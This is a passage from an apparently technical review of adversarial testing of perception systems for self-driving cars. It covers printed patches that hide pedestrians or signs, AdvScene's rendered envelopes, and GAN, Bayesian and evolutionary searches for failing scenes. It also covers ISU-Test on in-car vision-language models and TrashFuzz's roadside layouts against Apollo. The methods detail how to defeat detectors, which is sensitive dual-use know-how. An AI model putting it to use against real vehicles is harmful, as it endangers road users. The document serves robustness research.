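Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches and photographed them on vehicles and people. They describe the success rates as high, but they show only example pictures and give no counts. All their numbers come from patches pasted into image files.

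### How many pedestrians actually disappear?

A fall in mAP can also exaggerate the danger. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which a patch brings mAP close to zero although the detector still puts boxes on every pedestrian. The patch has split one good box into several small ones, or shrunk it to the person's upper body, and none of these boxes reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, but a car that received one would still brake.

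Under a proposed stricter rule, a pedestrian counts as hidden only if no box overlaps them at all, and an image counts as a success if at least one pedestrian in it is hidden. A patch from T-SEA, an earlier method, was computed on YOLOv4 and tested on YOLOv3. It succeeded on 52% of pedestrians by the usual rule and on 36% of images by the stricter one. The share of pedestrians hidden by the stricter rule is probably lower still, since one hidden pedestrian is enough for an image to count.

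Researchers in this area usually train patches on photographs about 600 pixels wide. The driving datasets that Cao and colleagues used have images 1,200 to 1,900 pixels wide, in which people take up a much smaller part of the frame. The team therefore padded some of the training photographs with empty borders, which makes the person smaller relative to the image without changing their size in pixels. They also added box overlap to the loss, so that optimising the patch lowers both the detector's confidence in a box and the box's fit to the pedestrian.

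Patches computed this way on Faster R-CNN succeeded on an average of 56.5% of images across seven driving datasets, compared with 45.9% for T-SEA. The results ranged from 44% on KITTI to 68% on nuImages. Every pedestrian in these images wore the patch, and an image counted as a success if the detector missed at least one of them. The figures therefore overstate how often a single attacker could hide one particular person.

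Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack several parts of the detector together in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, combining one loss for confidence, one for box position and one for duplicate removal. The third loss, oddly, pushes confident boxes apart, which should make duplicate removal keep more of them, as with Daedalus. It may help mainly because it also lowers the boxes' confidence.

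### Testing a patch in a rebuilt scene

Photographs of a printed patch are the best evidence of how well it works, but each one records a single position, and driving past an altered sign thousands of times isn't safe. Pasting the patch into images is easy but treats it as a flat picture. A simulator allows any camera position, but its streets are usually invented. AdvScene combines these approaches by reconstructing a real place from photographs and putting one fixed patch into it.

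The rebuilding uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour. Software adjusts them until pictures rendered from the model match the photographs, and can then render the scene from positions where no camera stood. Yuan and Zhang proceed in four steps:

1. Photograph the clean object from many sides and build the splat model.
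2. Choose one view, the anchor view, and compute a patch for it with an existing attack.
3. Attach that patch to the object in the model.
4. Render the scene from many other views, with and without the patch, and run the detector or classifier on the results.

The third step is the difficult one because only the anchor view shows what the patch should look like, and many arrangements of blobs would produce the same picture. For instance, a coloured sheet floating in front of the sign would look right only from the anchor view. AdvScene therefore leaves the existing blobs in place on the object's surface and changes only their colour and opacity. It adds small new blobs for the fine detail of the pattern and holds them close to a plane fitted to the front of the object. It uses renderings from other views, without the patch, to check that nothing outside the patch has changed.

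The result is a map of where the patch works, which they call its operational envelope:

ℰ = {θ : S(θ) = 1}

S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under viewing condition θ and 0 otherwise. θ has nine numbers: three for the camera's orientation, three for its position relative to the object, one for zoom and two for shifts of the image. Like μ in SADA, θ is a list of scene parameters, but here every scene contains the same patch.

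### Renders and flat overlays against photographs

To check the method, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects: three traffic signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs per scene and rendered the model from the same camera positions. For comparison, they also warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a clean render. The goal was to make an image classifier give one particular wrong label. The table shows the success rate in per cent.

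| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | AdvScene renders | Flat overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 58.55 | 50.02 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 31.71 | 57.66 |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19 | 0.00 | 59.85 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 63.74 | 44.47 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 53.40 | 47.19 |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89 | 61.63 | 55.60 |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70 | 42.17 | 13.89 |
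| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24 | 34.79 | 8.33 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 45.96 | 51.72 |

Close up and at a steep angle, the overlays predicted success in about 60% of views, but the real patch almost never worked. With the camera nearly head-on, the overlays underestimated the patch's success rate by 11 to 16 percentage points at every distance. Results from experiments that paste patches into images, including the driving results above, could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the mix of views.

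Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% agreement between renders and photographs, but this figure makes the match look closer than it is. It is 100 minus the difference between the two overall averages, 45.96 and 45.26, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The overlays score 93.54% by the same measure, even though they were wrong by 60 points in one row. The average absolute error across the eight rows is 6 points for the renders and 19 for the overlays, so the renders are clearly better. Their worst errors come beyond 3 m, where they overstated success by 15 to 17 points, probably because the object covers fewer pixels and small faults in the reconstruction matter more.

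The printed patch could still work at a steep angle. At 1–3 m and 45° or more, it succeeded in 66.89% of photographs, its best result in the table. This may be because different objects dominate different rows, which could easily happen with only seven scenes. The near-zero result applies to steep views from under a metre, and a car is rarely that close to a sign.

### Patches in driving scenes

Yuan and Zhang rebuilt 28 scenes containing traffic signs from the Waymo Open Dataset, which was recorded by cameras on Waymo's self-driving cars. They computed patches meant to hide the signs from two detectors, YOLOv8 and the fast transformer detector RT-DETR. They did the same with 59 scenes of everyday objects from the CO3D dataset. They made 2,457 views of each scene by varying one of the nine numbers at a time.

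In both sets, the attack gain was highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away. It fell faster in the driving scenes, where signs are smaller, more often seen at an angle and surrounded by more clutter. It also fell faster in one direction than the other, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only and the anchor view was already oblique. Only movement in that direction turns the sign further from view or pushes it towards the edge of the picture.

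The two detectors failed to detect the sign under different conditions, even in the same scenes. Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 depends more on local texture, which a patch disrupts directly, while RT-DETR can use the rest of the image. They did not test this explanation. Whatever the reason, two detectors that fail equally often at the anchor view can fail at very different rates a few metres further along the road.

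The driving results have less support than the rest of the study. The physical check used a classifier, so no photographs confirm the maps for either detector. Beyond 3 m, renders overstated success for the classifier, and cars usually see signs from much farther away than that. A road sign is larger than a book and covers more pixels at the same distance, which should help, but nobody has measured by how much. The sweeps vary one number at a time, so they provide little evidence about combinations, such as a sign that is both far away and at an angle. The general shape of the curves is more credible than any particular value on them.

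The study also leaves out changing light, shadows, weather and motion blur, and it tests the camera's detector or classifier without LiDAR or sensor fusion. A flat print changes an object's colours but hardly affects its shape, which LiDAR measures. An attacker who wants to deceive both sensors would need to build or alter an object, and AdvScene does not cover such objects.

### Which design choices keep a patch working

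Yuan and Zhang also used AdvScene to test how one part of the attack, the strength of the EOT transformations, affects the envelope. They ran this test on the CO3D scenes, again with a classifier. Patches computed without EOT had almost no success away from the anchor view. Mild transformations helped a little and strong ones helped a lot, but increasing their strength further brought no consistent improvement.

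Nearly all the benefit came from the geometric transformations, such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Patches computed only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera quality, had success rates close to zero at most distances and angles. This agrees with the experience of 2017, when camera movement was the main obstacle. Larger patches succeeded more often, but they still failed at unfavourable distances and steep angles. Round and square patches did about equally well.

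Most attacks also include terms that keep the colours printable and the pattern smooth. These terms barely changed where the patch worked, and neither did a penalty on the L2 size of the pattern. Yuan and Zhang conclude from the L2 result that attackers could make patches less conspicuous without losing much effectiveness. This may not conflict with the need for large visible changes, because a penalty does not guarantee that the change will be small. Lu and colleagues also used such a penalty, and their most effective sign was their most garish.

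### Computing the pattern through the renderer

In AdvScene, the attacker computes the patch on flat images and the renderer comes in only afterwards, for testing. Other attacks put the renderer inside the search. With a differentiable renderer, the chain rule connects the detector's loss L to the pattern p through the rendered image I:

∂L/∂p = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂p

The first factor is the pixel gradient from ordinary backpropagation. The second comes from the renderer and describes how each pixel changes with each part of the pattern from that camera position. It shrinks where the object's surface turns away from the camera and is zero where something blocks the view. The attacker averages the product of the two factors over many camera positions, as in EOT, but the views now follow the geometry of a three-dimensional object instead of a warped flat picture.

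Athalye and colleagues optimised the surface texture of solid objects in 2017, and classifiers then mislabelled the real objects from many angles at a roughly fixed distance. Splat models extend the approach to objects rebuilt from photographs. Yuan and Zhang list several attacks of this kind from 2025, including PGA, which computes a camouflage for the whole object, and BiTAA, which targets object detection and depth estimation together. Yuan and Zhang's own results on EOT suggest that such patterns should work from more positions than a flat patch. AdvScene doesn't test this, because it uses only flat patches computed from a single view.

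## How does an adversary search for scenes that a detector gets wrong?

A scene-level attacker has only a few numbers to set, but most renderers give no gradient to show which way to change them. The attacker therefore works by trial and error. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, set out the procedure as a loop:

1. Choose a list of scene parameters.
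2. Render an image from the list.
3. Run the detector on the image.
4. Score the detector's output, and store the score with the parameters and the image.
5. Return to step 1, unless the loop has found a failure, spent its budget or covered enough of the space.

In the simplest example, three numbers set a car's sideways position on a road, its distance and the image's contrast. To move the car away, the software shrinks it towards the vanishing point, where the edges of the road meet. Varying the three numbers can produce only a tiny share of all possible images, but every image produced this way shows a car on a road.

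Dreossi and colleagues rendered 1,000 images of a Honda Civic on one countryside road. SqueezeDet, a detector designed for driving, generally scored well but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. An early version of YOLO became less confident as the car got farther away and had a blind spot on the far left. The experiment used only one car and one background, so it can't show whether these blind spots would appear on other roads.

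Later work keeps the loop and changes mainly how step 1 chooses the next scene.

### Grids and random samples

A grid search tests every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. This works for two or three parameters but not for the eight in SADA, the scene-level attack on YOLOv3 by Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem. A budget of 20,000 renders allows only three values of each, because 3⁸ is 6,561 and 4⁸ is 65,536. If a detector fails only when the camera looks down at between 50 and 60 degrees, a grid with three camera angles could easily miss the failure. Random sampling draws a new value of every parameter for each render, so the same budget tests 20,000 different angles.

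Random points also leave gaps and form clumps. Dreossi and colleagues used a Halton sequence, a fixed recipe for points that fill a space more evenly. The measure of evenness is discrepancy. For any box J inside the parameter space,

D(J) = | share of the points inside J − share of the volume inside J |

If 35 of 1,000 points land in a box that holds 2% of the space, the discrepancy of that box is 0.015. A Halton sequence keeps the largest discrepancy over all boxes small.

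Random sampling needs only the detector's outputs, and many machines can render scenes at once. Sampling also provides an estimate of how often the detector fails within the chosen limits. A guided search can't provide this directly, because it favors scenes where the detector is likely to fail. However, sampling can easily miss rare failures. If one scene in 10,000 defeats the detector, 1,000 random renders have only about a 10% chance of including one.

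### Bayesian optimisation

Random sampling ignores what earlier renders have revealed. If a car scores 0.35 from 40 degrees above, it will probably score about the same from 42 degrees. Bayesian optimisation uses this by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried scene μ and says how uncertain the prediction is. Scenes close to μ count most in the prediction. In the version that Dreossi and colleagues propose, the next scene is the one that minimises

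m(μ) − κ · s(μ)

where m is the predicted score, s is its uncertainty and κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose that one scene has a predicted score of 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.55 with an uncertainty of 0.20. With κ = 2, the first comes to 0.30 and the second to 0.15, so the search renders the second. Its predicted score is higher, but the model knows so little about that region that the true score could be very low.

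This method suits slow renders because it tries to make each one informative. Dreossi and colleagues describe it but used only the Halton sequence in their case study. The method depends on similar scenes having similar scores, but a detector's confidence can jump, for instance when a pole begins to cover a car's headlights. In the standard form, fitting the model to ten times as many renders also takes about a thousand times as much computation. Each choice has to wait for the previous result, so the work is hard to split among machines. Hamdi and colleagues ran the method for 10,000 steps against YOLOv3 but left it out of their slower driving experiments for these reasons. They also observed that the search gradually concentrates around the lowest score, so the failures it finds later may be variations on one failure.

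### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of scenes. It selects those on which the detector does worst, combines the parameters of two parents (crossover), makes random changes to the offspring (mutation), and repeats. It doesn't need gradients or a statistical model of the score, and it can handle choices that have no natural order, such as the type of car. The offspring in each generation can be evaluated in parallel on different machines. But the search needs many renders, and someone has to choose the population size and the mutation rate.

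Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, tested this kind of search on a segmentation network instead of a detector. The search varied the position and heading of a car in AirSim, an open-source simulator, and a second network made the images look more like photographs. The score was the IoU between the true car pixels and the pixels the network labelled "car". A population of 12 scenes over 100 generations gave 1,200 evaluations.

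Attaoui and colleagues wanted varied failures as well as severe ones, so they searched for scenes with a low score that also differed greatly from the scenes already found. They measured difference by comparing features from an image classifier rather than pixels, because turning the camera slightly shifts every pixel but leaves the situation the same. A scene ranks highly if no other scene beats it on both measures.

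| Search | Median IoU for cars | IoU at the worst quarter | Median difference between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 0.58 | 10.99 |
| Low score only | 0.67 | 0.00 | 12.83 |
| Low score and variety | 0.77 | 0.00 | 14.97 |

In both guided searches, the network identified no car pixels in at least a quarter of the images. Dropping the second goal produced lower scores and less variety. The comparison with random sampling somewhat favours the two-goal search. Its figures cover an archive of about 720 images, in which a lower-scoring image could replace a similar, higher-scoring one, whereas the random figures cover nearly all 1,200 images. Filtering the random images in the same way would probably narrow the gap.

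A search will also find failures from which a tester would learn little, if the score rewards them. A segmentation network fails easily when the camera faces the door of the next car, so Attaoui and colleagues excluded images in which cars filled 40% of the picture or more. DeepJanus, another search method in their comparison, mostly found failures on cars so far away that they covered only a few pixels.

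### Gradients through a renderer

A differentiable renderer lets an attacker use the chain rule, as with a printed pattern, to compute the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the scene parameters. The attacker moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the score, keeps the result within the limits, and renders the scene again, much as in PGD. This also requires white-box access to the detector.

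Exact gradients save far less work in a search over a few scene parameters than they do for pixel noise. With eight parameters, the attacker can render the original scene, then render it again eight times with one parameter slightly changed each time. These nine renders give an approximate gradient even when the renderer and the detector are both black boxes. For the 921,600 values of a small photograph, this method would take 921,601 runs of the detector per step. A differentiable renderer is therefore more useful when the scene has a long description, such as one listing thousands of points on an object's surface. Hamdi and colleagues mention a 2019 attack by Xiao and colleagues that is of this kind and works on 3D meshes.

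This method has trouble with the edges of objects. As a car moves sideways, a pixel at its outline switches abruptly from car to road, so ordinary rendering code has no useful gradient there, although the outline carries much of the information about where the car is. Differentiable renderers have to treat edges specially, for example by softening them. The choice between a van and a bus has no gradient at all. Where a gradient exists, following it leads only to the nearest dip in the score, so an attacker has to start from many different scenes to find separate failures.

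### SADA's generator

The methods above look for individual scenes. Hamdi and colleagues set out to learn the whole distribution of failures, so that they could draw as many new ones as they liked. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns random numbers, z, into a list of eight scene parameters, rather than the image a GAN usually produces. The discriminator, D, estimates whether a list is a real example or came from the generator.

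The "real examples" should be scenes that defeat the detector, and nobody has a collection of those at the start. Hamdi and colleagues made one for each of 12 classes, from cars and buses to chairs and boats:

1. Draw 20,000 random lists of scene parameters.
2. For each list, pick one of the class's 3D models at random, place it in a street scene in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, and render an image. There were 100 models across the 12 classes.
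3. Run YOLOv3 and record its highest confidence in the correct class.
4. Keep the 100 lists with the lowest confidence, S.
5. Train the GAN on S.
6. Draw 250 new lists from the generator, render them, and count the share with a confidence of 0.3 or less.

The training in step 5 solves

min_G max_D E_{μ∈S}[log D(μ)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving high values to lists from S and low values to the generator's lists. The generator lowers it by producing lists that the discriminator can't distinguish from those in S. Both networks are small, with two layers each, and nearly all the computing goes into the 240,000 renders.

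A second version adds a step that Hamdi and colleagues call boosting. They score only part of the first generator's output, to save rendering, and add five copies of that part to the original 20,000 lists. They then select the worst 100 again and train a new generator on them. Because of the copies, the new training set could contain as few as 20 different scenes.

### What defeated YOLOv3

This table shows the percentage of scenes on which YOLOv3 failed for each of five kinds of vehicle, and the average across all 12 classes.

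| How the scenes were chosen | Car | Bus | Truck | Motorbike | Bicycle | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.9 | 65.7 | 70.8 | 40.3 | 18.6 | 46.2 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 42.0 | 91.6 | 75.6 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 56.1 |
| Generator | 81.6 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 45.2 | 44.0 | 74.5 |
| Boosted generator | 67.4 | 100 | 100 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 80.5 |

The summary of the same experiment gives the random average as 45.7%. On average, the generator beat random sampling by about 28 percentage points, and boosting added another six, but results varied greatly by class. Boosting helped with motorbikes but lowered the success rate for cars by 14 points, and the plain generator did slightly worse than Bayesian optimisation on bicycles. With 250 scenes per class, chance alone can move a figure by up to about six points either way.

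The result for Bayesian optimisation may understate what the method can do. Hamdi and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the optimiser's last 1,000 scenes and tested fresh samples from the mixture, rather than counting the failures that the optimiser found. Those samples were spread almost as widely as random scenes. The other baselines also look weak. A support vector machine and a Gaussian process learned from all 20,000 scores, then picked the scenes they predicted would score lowest. Both did about as well as random choice, but for benches the Gaussian process achieved only 15.6%, compared with 42.7% for random choice. A model that selects expected failures should not do so much worse than chance, so it probably fitted the data badly.

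The eight numbers don't specify which 3D model appears, which is a problem for every method. The same camera and light might make YOLOv3 fail with one truck but not another, so a low score in the training set can be due to the truck as much as the view.

For most objects, the detector failed on views from above, towards the front or the rear. Strong reflections off the surface also raised the failure rate. Colour mattered little, although the generator tended to use colours close to the background. Photographs of toy vehicles from matching angles produced some of the same errors.

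In a separate test, Hamdi and colleagues put a pole that covered 15% of the image between the camera and the object, and let the adversary choose the camera's two angles and the pole's sideways position. YOLOv3 missed a detailed car model in 32.4% of renders when these values were chosen at random, and in 94.8% when the generator chose them.

### How much of the failure distribution did the generator learn?

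On average, YOLOv3 failed on 37.1% of the original renders, or about 7,420 of the 20,000 for each class. The GAN learned from the worst 100, a little over 1% of the known failures. Because these were chosen for their extreme scores, they don't approximate the full distribution of failures. They leave out every scene that YOLOv3 missed less badly, even though those scenes are failures by the same threshold. Hamdi and colleagues' argument that the generator would learn the full distribution assumes that the set of failures grows without limit.

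The generator's samples also varied very little. Each parameter runs from −1 to 1, and values spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation of 0.577. The standard deviation averaged 0.119 for the generator's samples and 0.100 for the boosted generator's. Evenly spread values with a standard deviation of 0.119 cover about a fifth of the range. If that held for all eight parameters independently, the samples would fill about three millionths of the parameter space, while failures occupy more than a third of it. This estimate treats the samples as filling a box, which is surely too simple, but no reasonable correction would close such a large gap.

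The generator also failed to reproduce the variety of its training set. Hamdi and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian distribution to the worst 100 scenes, and samples from it had an average standard deviation of 0.548. A fitted Gaussian has the same spread as its data, so the 100 scenes must have been scattered across most of the space. The generator's lack of variety looks like partial mode collapse, a common fault in which a GAN learns to produce one kind of example well but not others. Hamdi and colleagues checked for collapse by plotting samples and confirming that the standard deviation was above zero, which rules out only the most extreme form.

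The generator is therefore better at producing many examples of one weakness than at finding all the detector's weaknesses. The random renders already provide 7,420 failures per class, which a tester looking for the full range could group directly by camera angle and light.

The random baseline also fails 1.2 to 1.3 times as often as the 20,000 original renders in all 12 classes. This difference is unexplained, since both sets come from uniform sampling and should fail equally often. Chance would not produce such a steady ratio, and it seems more likely that Hamdi and colleagues counted the two sets differently. If the higher figure is right, the 100 training scenes are an even smaller share of the failures.

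### Why random scenes failed so often

When a detector fails on 46.2% of random scenes, failures are easy to find without a search, so a search is only worthwhile if it has some other benefit. Collecting 100 failures takes about 216 renders with random sampling and about 124 with the boosted generator, but training the generator first takes another 20,000 renders.

Much of the high baseline seems to come from the 3D models. In one experiment, Hamdi and colleagues varied only the camera and light directions. YOLOv3 failed on 70.4% of random views of a simple car with a uniform surface, but on 26.0% of random views of a detailed, fully textured one. For motorbikes, it failed on 53.2% of views of a simple model, and on 10.4% and 13.2% of views of two detailed ones.

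The search also found views of the crude models that did not transfer to detailed ones. The generator trained on the simple car chose views that defeated YOLOv3 in 96.4% of renders. The same views of the detailed car never defeated the detector, although random views of that car did about a quarter of the time. Views found on the detailed car defeated the detector 90.4% of the time when applied to the simple one. Anyone who searches with crude models should at least repeat the worst scenes with more detailed ones.

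The detailed car is also the clearest evidence that guided search can be worth the effort. The generator raised its failure rate from 26.0% to 88.8%, a gain of 63 points, compared with 26 points on the simple car. But on one of the detailed motorbikes, the generator reached only 16.8%, barely above the 13.2% for random views.

### Three parameters instead of eight

Hamdi and colleagues also attacked a complete driving policy, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed without drawing boxes around objects. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the adversary could change the camera's height, its tilt and the weather. The policy counted as failing if it completed 60% or less of its trips. Each evaluation took about 15 minutes, so they ran only 1,000, or about 250 hours of simulation.

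| How the settings were chosen | Straight road | One turn | Full route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8% | 18% | 48% |
| Support vector machine | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Generator | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Boosted generator | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Simple methods matched the generator here, and on the full route they also found more varied failures. The Gaussian process's settings had a standard deviation of 0.700, compared with 0.058 for the boosted generator's. With three parameters, 1,000 samples are dense enough for an ordinary statistical model to locate the failures. The generator did better than the simple methods in larger spaces. For a racing drone on tracks defined by five movable points, the boosted generator reached 92%, compared with 44% for the best simple method.

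Weather had the least effect on the driving policy, which had been trained in several kinds of weather but with only one camera position. Small changes in the camera's height or tilt had a large effect. A manufacturer that moves its software to a taller vehicle would want to know about this sensitivity, and a grid search over camera height and tilt would have revealed it without a GAN.

### Searches on recent models

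Few published studies seem to use guided search to find road scenes that current detectors get wrong. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 either searches scenes inside the car or samples road scenes at random.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) uses ISU-Test to search for scenes inside the car that vision-language models get wrong. These models take a picture and a written question and answer in text. Carmakers are considering them for monitoring the cabin, for example to notice an unfastened seat belt. Sorokin and Friedl tested two general-purpose models from 2025 (GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash), a small open model called MoonDream2, and two prototypes from BMW.

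Each scene has 19 features, including the driver's build and expression, the seat belt, the position of a phone, a child seat, luggage and the light. An evolutionary search changes and recombines them to find wrong answers and scenes unlike those already tried. The model answers 12 questions about each picture, and a perfect score is 1. An error about the driver's gender or expression, or about a cola bottle or can, lowers the score by 0.05, and any other error lowers it by 0.10. The table gives the percentage of scenes that count as failures under two rules.

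| Model | Any error: ISU-Test | Any error: random | Threshold 0.8: ISU-Test | Threshold 0.8: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2 | 71.7 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 | 38.2 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| BMW prototype | 66.5 | 37.2 | 20.8 | 5.7 |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7 | 30.0 | 14.2 | 2.3 |
| MoonDream2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Sorokin and Friedl report failure rates up to ten times higher than with random scenes. That figure is for Gemini at the threshold of 0.8, when a failure requires at least two wrong answers. If any error counts, the search at most roughly doubles the rate, because random scenes already fail so often. MoonDream2 fails on every random scene under both rules, so a search can't raise its rate unless the threshold is much lower. At 0.5, ISU-Test's scenes fail 64% of the time and random ones 52.5%. As with SADA, the search helps more when failures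 are rare, and it helped most with the serious failures that a tester would most want to find.

The strict rule also makes GPT-5-Chat look worse than it probably is. Its most common mistake was describing a happy driver as serious, which hardly matters for safety. The other models most often misjudged which way the baby seat faced, which could matter a good deal if there is an airbag in front of the seat.

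Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing pictures by similarity to compare how many kinds of failure each method found. In the question task, ISU-Test found more failures than random sampling, but they covered practically the same number of groups. In a second task, where the models wrote a free description of the scene, ISU-Test reached many more groups (for Gemini, 86% against 24% for random sampling). However, the score in that task measures similarity to a template sentence, so an accurate description in unusual words can count as a failure.

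They also recreated 53 of the scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby. For 89% of the answers, the lighter BMW prototype was either right on both versions or wrong on both. This is weaker evidence than it seems that failures carry over, because the sample included scenes that the prototype had passed, and the 89% includes answers that were right both times.

For road scenes, the most recent evidence comes from placing objects at random. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint unusual objects into photographs of streets. They then ran four open-vocabulary detectors, including Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, on the edited photographs, with Faster R-CNN for comparison.

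In the first experiment, they replaced the object in each of 179 photographs with 20 generated ones, always in the same place. The misses were concentrated in the same photographs whatever the object was. When they repeated this with other generator settings, the ranking of photographs by number of misses hardly changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. The ranking for the real objects was also similar, but the correlations were weaker, at 0.44 to 0.61.

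They then selected a few scenes and made 2,000 versions of each, with a random object at a random place on the road. Grounding DINO's misses were clustered, so that it almost always found objects in some parts of a road and repeatedly missed them in others, even in scenes that had seemed easy or hard in the first experiment. The clusters remained when they painted a robot every time into a photograph from a driving dataset. Location therefore seems to matter more than the type of object. However, the generated objects all had about the same size in pixels, so one far up the road would look much too large, which may explain some of the blind spots.

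The blind spots differed between scenes, detectors and prompts, so an attacker can't learn them once and reuse them everywhere. Changing only the prompt from "object" to "something on the street" raised the share of painted objects that Grounding DINO missed from 16% to 54%.

Mütze and colleagues didn't use the results of one render to choose the next, but their clusters suggest that a guided search would work well here. If neighbouring positions tend to fail together, a Gaussian process could map the boundary of a region where the detector fails with far fewer than 2,000 images, though the search would have to start again for each new street.

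## Can ordinary objects, light and weather cause failures?

Some of the SADA scenes would never occur on a road, and a failure matters more to a tester if the scene could occur in any city. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures with TrashFuzz, a program that moves roadside bins, benches, trees and hydrants around until a simulated self-driving car breaks a traffic law. None of the objects has an odd shape or a printed pattern. The car ran Apollo 7.0, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator, and the search had access only to Apollo's outputs.

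### Placement rules as a limit on the search

Sun and colleagues needed placement rules that would exclude a bin in the middle of the road but allow ordinary street layouts. They wrote 12 rules as formulas, based on Singapore's code for work on public streets, its guidelines on trees, and three waste companies' advice on bins. For example, a tree must stand more than 3 m from a lamp post. Bins must be at least 0.5 m from each other and from walls and mailboxes, and a bin on a footpath must leave more than 1.5 m free. TrashFuzz discards any layout that breaks a rule.

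Sun and colleagues measured how much the rules exclude by scattering objects at random over an area 150 m long and 60 m wide in front of the car. With one object, 56% of the layouts obeyed all the rules, but with seven, only 1.6% did. At seven objects, a search without the rules would spend nearly all its time on layouts that break them. The low figure mostly reflects objects landing on or too near the road, which is part of the area, so it doesn't mean that legal layouts are rare on real streets.

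The rules also hardly restrict how objects combine. If each object had a 56% chance of landing in a legal place regardless of the others, all seven would do so 1.7% of the time, which is almost exactly the measured figure. One of the rules does nothing at all. It is meant to keep other objects from standing between a bin and the road, and its formula requires that

distance(object, road) + distance(bin, object) > distance(bin, road)

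This is true of almost any three positions, because a detour is longer than a straight line. An object 10 cm off the line between the bin and the road meets this condition, and so did every random layout.

Even with better formulas, a legal layout may still be rare. For example, five bins and benches could be legally placed in the positions that most disrupt Apollo, but very few streets may have that layout.

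### Measuring the distance to a broken law

The search needs a score that shows how close a drive came to breaking a law, even when the car broke none. Sun and colleagues write each law as a formula over the record of a drive and compute a number from it called the robustness, ρ. For a speed limit of 100 km/h,

ρ = min over t of (100 − speed(t))

where t runs over every moment of the drive. If the car's top speed was 90 km/h, ρ is 10. If it was 97 km/h, ρ is 3. At 100 km/h or more, ρ is zero or negative, and the car has broken the law. The formula takes the minimum because one moment of speeding is enough.

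When a law has two conditions, its robustness is the smaller of their values, so a search would keep targeting whichever condition is easier to break. Sun and colleagues therefore split the laws into separate violation goals. For example, a rule that the speed must stay between 10 and 100 km/h gives two goals, driving too slowly and driving too fast. They derived 82 goals from the 24 Chinese traffic laws they could test in the simulator.

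TrashFuzz describes each object by its distance ahead of the car's starting point, its distance to the side, its rotation and its type. It changes one object at a time, runs a drive for each change, and builds the next layout from the change that altered ρ most relative to the change's size. With five objects, each round takes six drives, so the limit of 620 drives allows about 100 rounds. This method guides the search only roughly, because an object's type is a catalogue number and the slope of ρ with respect to it is meaningless. Also, some laws concern speeds and others distances, so unless the program rescales ρ, a law can dominate the search because of its units.

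### What Apollo got wrong

TrashFuzz found layouts in which Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws. In most of these cases the car hesitated or failed to move on. Sun and colleagues traced this behaviour to two kinds of perception error, although the simulated camera images and LiDAR points looked normal.

The first kind of failure concerns the objects themselves. Apollo classified bins as pedestrians or bicycles and waited for them to move. It also merged neighbouring objects, detecting two bins as a vehicle, or a bin and a bench as one unknown object. These errors lasted several frames, so the majority vote over recent frames that Lu and colleagues proposed would probably not have removed them.

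The second kind concerns traffic lights. When a few objects stood in certain places along the route, Apollo reported a red or yellow light whatever the real colour and stopped indefinitely. With one arrangement of bins, it reported a red light as green. Sun and colleagues attribute these errors to an overload of the traffic-light perception system, which they inferred rather than observed. They ran Apollo and the simulator on separate desktop computers, kept Apollo's average delay below 0.1 seconds, and reproduced each problem at least three times. The average could stay that low even if Apollo lagged briefly as the car approached the light, so a faster computer might not make this error.

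### How much of this was due to the objects?

Apollo broke some laws even when the roadside was empty. Sun and colleagues varied the number of added objects, ran four rounds with each number, and counted how many of the 82 violation goals Apollo met.

| Added objects | Goals met (average) | Lowest and highest round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5–9 |
| 1 | 13.25 | 11–17 |
| 2 | 13 | 10–15 |
| 5 | 18 | 15–21 |
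| 7 | 19.75 | 17–22 |

With five objects on the roadside, Apollo met 18 goals, 11 more than with an empty roadside. The increase is a better measure of the attack than the total, and it corresponds to attack gain for a printed patch. Adding one object produces about half of the increase seen with seven, so an elaborate layout isn't necessary.

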